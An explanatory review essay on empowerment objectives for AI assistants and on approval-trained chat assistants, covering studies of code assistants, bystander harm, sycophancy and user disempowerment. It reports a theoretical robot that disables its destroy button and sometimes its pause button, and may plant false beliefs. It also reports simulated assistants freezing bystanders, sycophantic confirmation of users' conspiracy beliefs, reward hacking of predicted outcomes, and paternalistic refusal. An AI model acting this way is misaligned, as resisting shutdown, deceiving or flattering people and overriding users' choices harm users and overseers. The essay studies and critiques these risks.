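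The researchers tested such an assistant in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's part. In three kitchens, the pairs scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 points with the new assistant, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 when the assistant moved at random. Du and colleagues' method did worse than random movement in all three. In one kitchen, the new assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

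Myers and colleagues also prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a given level of effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every possible situation, and that people's wishes are spread evenly over all of them. The second assumption is unrealistic. Most arrangements of the objects in a kitchen, for example, interest no one, and an assistant that gives people control over those arrangements may not help them.

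### The Empower method

Many of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models that help people write code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common complaint that programmers accept a long block of suggested code and then have to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. An assistant that stopped before making the assumption would have saved them that work.

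Their method, Empower, prepares training examples from finished programs. It needs no ratings from users and no tests of whether the programs work.

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is what the programmer has typed so far.
2. Ask a language model how probable each following token was, a token being a word or part of a word. The model sees the code but not the problem that the code is meant to solve.
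3. Find the longest continuation whose total improbability stays below a threshold η:

   −log₂ p(continuation) < η

4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for i", the program continues "in range(n", and η is one bit, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 for the whole continuation.

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | In bits |
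|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| range | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| ( | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.63 |
| n | 0.3 | 0.194 | 2.36 |

The fourth token raises the total above one bit, so the assistant learns to write "in range(" and leave the rest to the programmer. How many times the loop should run depends on the program's purpose, which the programmer knows better than the assistant does.

The connection with empowerment runs through an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token:

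I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

When a token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the program. The assistant should therefore type it, so the programmer reaches the next real decision sooner.

The inequality guarantees that predictable tokens matter little, but unpredictable tokens may also matter little. For example, a programmer's choice between naming a variable "total" or "result" may be as hard to predict as their choice between two algorithms, and the assistant would stop in both places. The method also never calculates how much influence the programmer has afterwards. It is closer to a rule for leaving uncertain choices to the programmer than to a full attempt to maximise empowerment.

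### Tests with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants, using solutions to 4,138 competition problems. Another language model had written these solutions, which served as the "human" text in the training data. They paired each assistant with a larger language model that played the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and add up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds.

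The table shows the share of 554 problems on which the pair's program passed every test. The last column gives the best result among several alternatives, including the untrained assistant, a version limited to ten tokens, and versions trained on continuations of a fixed length.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
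| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, though its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. The acceptance rate for suggestions was a poor guide to success. With the larger simulated programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had the highest rates but produced fewer working programs. None of these comparisons includes a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show whether Empower is better than having no assistant.

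The researchers also ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player who walks around a grid and can fall into lava. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was an Empower model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

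| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletions (p = 0.012) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in relevance (p = 0.24) could well be. The 78% is 14 out of 18 people, which is consistent with a true figure from about 52% to 94%. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. This is reasonable evidence of a preference, though the group was small and worked on small problems.

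It is weaker evidence of greater control. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether participants finished more of the problem with either assistant, and people may simply like being interrupted less. People can even like an assistant that reduces their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' empowerment in the long run.

The threshold, η, also differed between the two tests. It was 0.32 bits for the simulated programmers, and at that setting the assistant in the loop example would write only "in". For the human study, the researchers chose 4 bits after a pilot. At that setting the assistant would write all four tokens, including the guess about how long the loop should run. The participants therefore preferred an assistant that made some uncertain choices for them, though fewer than the alternative made. Experiments seem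 to be needed to decide how much an assistant should write before it stops, and the answer may differ for beginners and experts.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Each of these assistants serves one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, ask how this affects other people nearby. In their example, an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. This can happen without the assistant intending it, or even representing the team as people.

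They define bystander disempowerment as a fall in a bystander's effective empowerment compared with what it would be under a reference assistant:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with later moments discounted. The bystander is disempowered if D is above zero. For example, if a colleague could choose among four free rooms under the reference assistant but only one under the trained assistant, the colleague's control over where to meet has fallen from 2 bits to 0, although the meeting can still take place.

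Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this must happen. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two. If

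η × δ > ε

then the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. With ten extra trade-offs that each cost the bystander at least 0.5 bits, and other gains of at most 3 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits overall. The result is close to bookkeeping, since it amounts to saying that losses outweigh gains. It is still useful for directing attention to the assistant's habits. A building with few meeting rooms makes trade-offs possible, but the harm depends on how often the assistant makes them.

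To see how often assistants do this, the researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals, which moved to a new square once reached. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps. Another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The reference assistant acted at random.

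| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximises user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a significant difference only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already accounted for those movements and gained less by stopping them.

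Assistants also caused harm in less obvious ways. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them back. It pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved the boxes because freeing the bystander did not help the user.

Any fall in empowerment counts under the definition, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would disempower them in about half the layouts, and only the 96% is far above that. The random reference assistant would sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, which makes a trained assistant that leaves the boxes alone look harmful, but a reference assistant that stood still would also have left the bystander trapped. The layouts started with boxes around the user, so they do not show how often such conflicts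 arise in an office or a hospital.

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the others, but it also caused the user to reach fewer goals. Someone therefore has to decide how much the bystander's control should count against the user's, just as a planner must choose weights for a social welfare function.

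### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) offer a way to make that decision and a different measure of each person's power. They object that Klyubin's measure has no clear connection with people's ability to achieve goals. Drawing on Sen's work, they begin with a long list of goals a person might have and ask how capable the person would be of reaching each one if they tried.

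The capability C for a goal is the probability that the person reaches it, reduced a little for each step it takes. If the person has already reached the goal, C is 1. Otherwise, C is γ times the average value of C at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.99³, or about 0.97.

A person's individual power combines these capabilities:

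I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The reliability parameter ζ must be above 1, which makes certain outcomes count for more than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose a canteen machine has two buttons and no delay. If one button gives pasta and the other gives rice, the user can get either for certain, and their power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Now suppose one button gives pasta or soup on the toss of a coin, and the other gives rice or salad in the same way. The user can get any given one of the four meals with a probability of 0.5, so their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because the button determines which of two distinct sets the meal comes from.

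The choice of ζ = 2 rests on a symmetry argument. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits. If the outcome is instead completely random whatever the person does, they should by symmetry have −log₂ k bits. Only ζ = 2 gives that value. This convention is tidy, but it is not evidence that people would accept the trade-off it implies between variety and reliability.

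To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ, the inequality parameter, sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. The table uses ξ = 1.

| Two people's individual power | Simple total | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 3 bits | 6 | 2 |
| 1 bit and 5 bits | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1 bit and 100 bits | 101 | 1.0 |

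An assistant that took its user from 3 bits of power to 5 and a bystander from 3 bits to 1 would leave the simple total unchanged but cut the aggregate by more than half. Giving the stronger person even more power would barely help, since the aggregate can never exceed the weaker person's power. Setting ξ = 2 protects weaker people even more. If four people have 1 bit each, nothing the assistant does for three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's only bit.

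Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms, one of which is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the aggregate. They acknowledge that the resulting aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

Population size is another difficulty. Adding a third person with 3 bits to two who already have 3 bits each lowers the aggregate from 2 to about 1.4, so a robot that counted future people this way could treat every birth as a loss. The formula is meant for a fixed set of people, and Heitzig and Potham expect population-ethics problems if anyone applies it on a very large scale.

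### How such an assistant would behave

The full objective also adds up aggregate power over time and over possible futures, again giving extra weight to the bad cases. The robot then favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because that score may result from an error in the measure. Heitzig and Potham worked out the consequences on paper for some simple situations.

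In one of them, the robot decides how many options to offer. People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, and the model describes this with a number β that is higher for more reliable choosers. The best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the person has the most power with about six options. The formula gives 1.09 bits for six options, compared with 0.63 bits for two and 0.65 for twenty. A robot that maximised Klyubin's measure would keep adding options.

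The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for the goal they have in mind is 0.89. If it asks once, the capability rises to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay reduces capability more than the extra check increases it.

Its behaviour towards an off switch is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable both its pause button and its destroy button. In most of the cases they examined, the robot left the pause button working but disabled the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In a numerical example where the robot's help was worth 10 bits, the robot also disabled the pause button if it expected the person to press that button more than about one time in eleven.

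Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if the truth would make it harder for them to cooperate. They reply to such concerns that the robot would do these things only when they increased aggregate human power, so it is not clear that they are undesirable. This defence is weak because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot's calculation has gone wrong, and in those cases its own estimate of human power is no reason to trust it. More practically, they suggest that designers could penalise the robot for leaving people with false beliefs, or have it plan on the assumption that it may one day break down or become corrupted. Planning for that possibility might give the robot a reason to let people stop it.

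### Options that nobody wants

The most basic objection to maximising people's options is that some options are worthless. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant which maximises information-theoretic empowerment can choose to give people control they have no use for instead of helping them.

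In one example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone cares about. With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The assistant chooses the board because it allows more histories, and the person cannot reach any goal. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

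The chat window that nobody reads at Maria's bank is a similar case. It gives her 0 bits of empowerment if the only outcome that counts is the bank's decision. If every stored message counts as a different state of the world, it gives her a very large number of bits, even though nothing she types can help her get a loan.

The example is artificial, but the measures also disagreed without a trap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and scored every state by information-theoretic empowerment, by a quantity based on individual power, and by how much an observer could learn about the person's goal. The scores tended to rise and fall together, but the same state scored highest only about half the time.

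Individual power avoids the switchboard problem because flipping the switches is not on the list of goals, but the measure then depends on what the list includes. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all goals alike, so someone who can choose among eight wallpapers has 3 bits of power, while someone who can choose only whether to have an operation has 1 bit. They acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the result. One remedy they consider is to count every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the need to write a list, but it would also make each setting of the switches a goal.

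Their other suggestion is more promising. The robot could learn roughly how likely people are to have each goal and weight the goals accordingly. This would bring back some of the guesswork the approach was meant to avoid, but it is easier to learn roughly what people in general want than what one person wants now. Du and colleagues proposed a similar combination after their grid experiment. Their assistant would infer the person's goal when the evidence was good and otherwise increase the person's control.

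Even a good list would not cover choices in which people willingly give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, and that no one would want an assistant to discourage them from having one. Much of what people value, including marriages and careers, involves giving up alternatives. A measure that counts having a child as one goal among many will allow for it to some extent, but a robot whose objective includes the parents' power in later years may still steer them away from it.

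Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig is an author of both papers.

### Relying on a model of people

These methods predict how a person will behave instead of guessing what the person wants. Empower needs a language model that can identify obvious code, but code the model labels as obvious may involve a real decision for a programmer with unusual plans. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs to predict what each person would do to pursue every goal on the list.

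Errors in that prediction can make an assistant condescending. In the menu example, a robot that estimates β as 1 will offer about two options. If the person's β is 3, the best number is about 19, so the robot withholds most of the choices the person could handle. The robot would also get little evidence of its mistake, because it never offers the longer menu. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

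They have not yet run experiments. Their conclusions about menus, confirmations and off switches come from small mathematical models, and they present some other expected behaviour, such as following social norms, as hypotheses without formal analysis. Yang and colleagues used only simulated people, whose behaviour did not change when they were blocked, and so did Myers and colleagues. The tests with real people involved 20 players landing a spacecraft and 18 programmers who spent 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither test lasted long enough to show whether people who let an assistant handle the predictable parts of a task become more capable of the rest, or less able to manage without it.

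## User approval and users' long-term interests in chat assistants

Developers mostly train chat assistants on people's approval, not on how much control people have over what happens next. A person picks the better of two answers or clicks a thumbs-up, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works well when the person can judge an answer on the spot, for example by running the code, but less well for advice about leaving a partner, because the person rates the answer long before finding out how the advice turned out.

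### From ratings to a reward

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same message and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score, r. A common version assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers that the preference model scores equally each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to write answers that score higher. According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers now also train on data generated from their written rules, but human feedback still plays a central role.

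Training a chat assistant on user ratings ignores what happens after the rating. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply, and it will probably please the user. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, but no single rating reflects that delay. If the user regrets it two months later, developers can't easily tell which of the many replies contributed, a difficulty researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Ratings are immediate and plentiful, so developers use them instead. Companies that charge by use or track how many users return also have a commercial reason to keep conversations pleasant.

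One predictable result is sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation, which mentioned an additional reward signal based on user feedback. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy at the time.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

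In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often such conversations risk what they call situational disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

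Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead them into believing that the land is degraded scrub. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, although they care more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that takes the wrong side, and they might submit it without reading it closely.

This definition is narrower than Kabeer's. A prisoner has few choices but still counts as empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues chose the definition partly because privacy rules limited them to single conversations, which reveal little about the rest of a person's life.

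Even a full transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, where the potential exists because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. A conversation with an assistant has this potential if the assistant confirms doubtful beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to it. The researchers identified actual disempowerment by looking for signs in the conversation, such as regret or steps the user took because of a false belief.

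To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the grading found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions | Less than 0.076% for each |
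| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made a value judgement that was not their own | None found |
| Severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

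More than 95% of the grades in a validation test fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a mild case graded as moderate still passes, and many of the study's results depend on the boundary between mild and moderate. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the assistant.

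The assistant usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them, and it rarely made things up outright. Some users described a plot against them over dozens of messages, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. It also wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Some users sent them and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users had asked for most of this help and seldom objected to it.

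Disempowerment was more common among users who treated the assistant as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it for daily life or were vulnerable. These are correlations, and a crisis could lead someone both to depend on an assistant and to make choices they regret.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

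Ratings of actual disempowerment were more mixed. Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgement, often because they already regretted it. But they gave above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs. People usually don't know when they are mistaken, so they have no reason to complain, and collecting more ratings would not fix this.

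The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to hand over decisions.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the release alone does not explain it. Several explanations are possible, and the data cannot separate them. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have reduced complaints about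 basic failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

To see whether a preference model would correct the problem, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best reply from samples of different sizes. If half of the replies to a prompt were disempowering, a preference model that always avoided them would pick one only when every reply in the sample was disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time with four replies. A model whose choices were unrelated to disempowerment would pick a disempowering reply 50% of the time.

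Using the real preference model to choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it gave little protection against them. The grading was noisy, though. Two replies with the same advice sometimes received different grades because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

### HumanAgencyBench

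Developers can also directly test how assistants treat people's ability to run their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action. It tests six behaviours, each with 500 messages written by a language model playing a user.

Another model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for every fault on a list, with a minimum score of zero. In one test, a statistics student wants to know why a measure of fit keeps falling, but asks for guidance rather than the answer. A reply loses seven points for giving the answer away and four for failing to ask guiding questions. Claude 3 Haiku suggested an experiment with random data and scored ten, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained the answer and scored zero.

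| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
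| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. On leaving important decisions to users, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models were not consistently better. Several of the latest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which most older models almost never did. But scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

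The newest models in the published results are GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, both from 2025, so the scores may not apply to the assistants people use now. Each test also covers only one reply, whereas dependence develops over many conversations. To check the marking, 468 people graded 900 of the replies. The marking model agreed with their average grade (0.58) better than individual people agreed with one another (0.32), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This supports the marking but also shows how much people disagree about what helps a user's agency.

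An assistant can show some of these behaviours, such as avoiding value manipulation, by doing what the user wants, but others, such as deferring a decision, require it to resist the user. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushback. On important decisions, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended something, and it lost points for this even though the user had asked for a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not train models to raise these scores, and that some users may reasonably prefer an assistant with lower ones.

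### A trial of personal advice

Neither study followed people after their conversations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did, in a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eight versions of a personal adviser or to a control group, which chatted about hobbies and interests. The eight versions varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they gave specific steps, and whether they had the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

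| Outcome | Personal advice compared with hobby chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the assistant's advice | 75.6% compared with 59.5% | Difference of 10 to 22 points |
| Well-being straight afterwards | 0.09 lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | 0.02 lower | 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher |

The well-being score combines questionnaires about mood, anxiety, stress and similar subjects. Talking about hobbies improved people's well-being at first, unlike talking about problems, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Giving the adviser personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also made their well-being at follow-up slightly better than advice without those details did, but no better than chatting about hobbies did.

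People who followed advice reported larger improvements than people who did not. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was worthless. It had no comparison group that talked to a friend or to nobody, and two or three weeks is too short to judge a change of career. It also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. The advice wasn't obviously bad, either. The researchers found that only 0.09% of the assistant's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models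 above the top-voted replies on Reddit.

People followed advice at similar rates whether the stakes were low or high, which should worry developers. More than 60% followed it when the stakes were high, although the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution. People do not follow advice blindly, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

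Longer use has had small effects on mental health, some good and some bad. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. A single conversation had no such effect. In a trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), users of a tool built to support mental health became slightly calmer over a semester, and their loneliness fell faster than the control group's. A system's purpose may therefore matter, although these trials differed in too many ways to compare directly.

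### Training for later results

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one assistant mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would decide whether to turn it on and choose the assistant's role, which could be a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary assistant would remain available for tasks such as coding and summarising. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal for this mode.

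The easiest way to assess whether a chat assistant serves users' long-term interests is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's point of view or live with uncertainty. But these features are proxies, and researchers would first have to show that they lead to better results for users. An assistant could learn to add a sentence about the other person's feelings to every reply without helping users understand those feelings.

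A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. Suppose the goal is for a user to be glad of a decision a month later, which earns 1 point, and the predicted chance at the start is 0.40. One reply raises the chance to 0.55 and earns 0.15. The next lowers it to 0.50 and loses 0.05. When the user later reports being glad, the remaining 0.50 arrives. The total is

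0.15 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.60

The total reward is the final result minus the starting prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. The assistant gets a signal after every reply but cannot gain overall by raising the prediction temporarily. This protection disappears if the company never collects the real result and rewards the prediction alone. The assistant could then learn to write replies that raise the prediction without improving the real result. And if the user being glad a month later is the wrong goal, this method will still train the assistant to pursue it.

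The most expensive approach is to compare whole conversations by their later results and favor those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This avoids dividing credit among replies, but the differences may be too small to detect. Suppose one style of advice improves later well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the trials above. A company would need follow-up answers from about 6,300 users given each style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

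Regret, like a thumbs-up, is a poor guide to false beliefs because users may still hold them. Most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. If they still felt no regret at a follow-up, those conversations would count as successes in training. Relying on regret can also favour timid advice, because people who never take a risk may not find out what they missed. A follow-up would therefore need to check facts and progress towards the user's goals as well as feelings.

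An evaluation of a chat assistant would also need to consider people other than the user. A user may feel clearer and happier after an assistant calls a friend selfish, even though the friend loses the relationship without having had a say. Anderson and colleagues propose limits on harm to others, but a survey of users would not measure that harm.

They acknowledge that follow-ups are noisy and could invade privacy, and they call for collecting as little data as possible, with consent. They also point out that companies already train on engagement and approval, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. This is a good argument for measuring later results, but the case for training on those results is weaker until someone shows that the measures work. Anderson and colleagues do not report a test of the coaching mode, and it would not reach everyone, since a person who believes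 an assistant has confirmed a plot against them has little reason to switch it on.

### When people want to defer

Many people deliberately hand decisions to an assistant. Someone who asks for a week of dinner plans would rather spend the time on other things, and someone who asks which of two job offers to take may have thought about it for days and want a clear opinion. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to follow others. But their rating of disempowerment potential depends heavily on how much a user delegates, so it can flag someone who is content to take good advice.

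Losing a skill does not always disempower people. Few people who navigate by GPS would be worse off if they forgot how to steer by the stars. In Sharma and colleagues' account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, know what they value or act accordingly. By that standard, forgetting how to format a CV is not disempowering, but losing the ability to tell a partner what is wrong might be. The standard leaves out dependence on the supplier. If a company raises its prices or withdraws a model, users who can no longer manage without it have lost some control, even if every earlier conversation served them well.

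An assistant that protects people from their own wishes may disempower them more directly. Suppose Maria, the cleaner who wanted to buy a van, asks an assistant to write her letter of resignation. The assistant could write the letter, write it and mention that many new cleaning businesses fail, or refuse and try to talk her into keeping her job. By refusing, it would replace her judgement about how much independence is worth with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that does this risks disempowering people, even when the aim is to help them.

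The warning about failed businesses is different because Maria can read it and still resign. Anderson and colleagues rely on this distinction when they answer the charge of paternalism. In their proposed mode, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch the mode off. They accept that default settings and labels would still steer people. Even so, a refusal could take the choice away from Maria, while a brief objection takes a few seconds to read.

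The evidence supports giving users' approval less weight on questions of fact than on choices about how to live. Users rated conversations highly after adopting false beliefs, and almost nobody wants to be wrong about whether they are under surveillance. No similar evidence shows that an assistant knows better than Maria whether she should work for herself. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety they would put ahead of empowerment. Most people would accept this exception for someone who is suicidal, but a company could extend it to anyone who seems upset.

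### What developers' rules say

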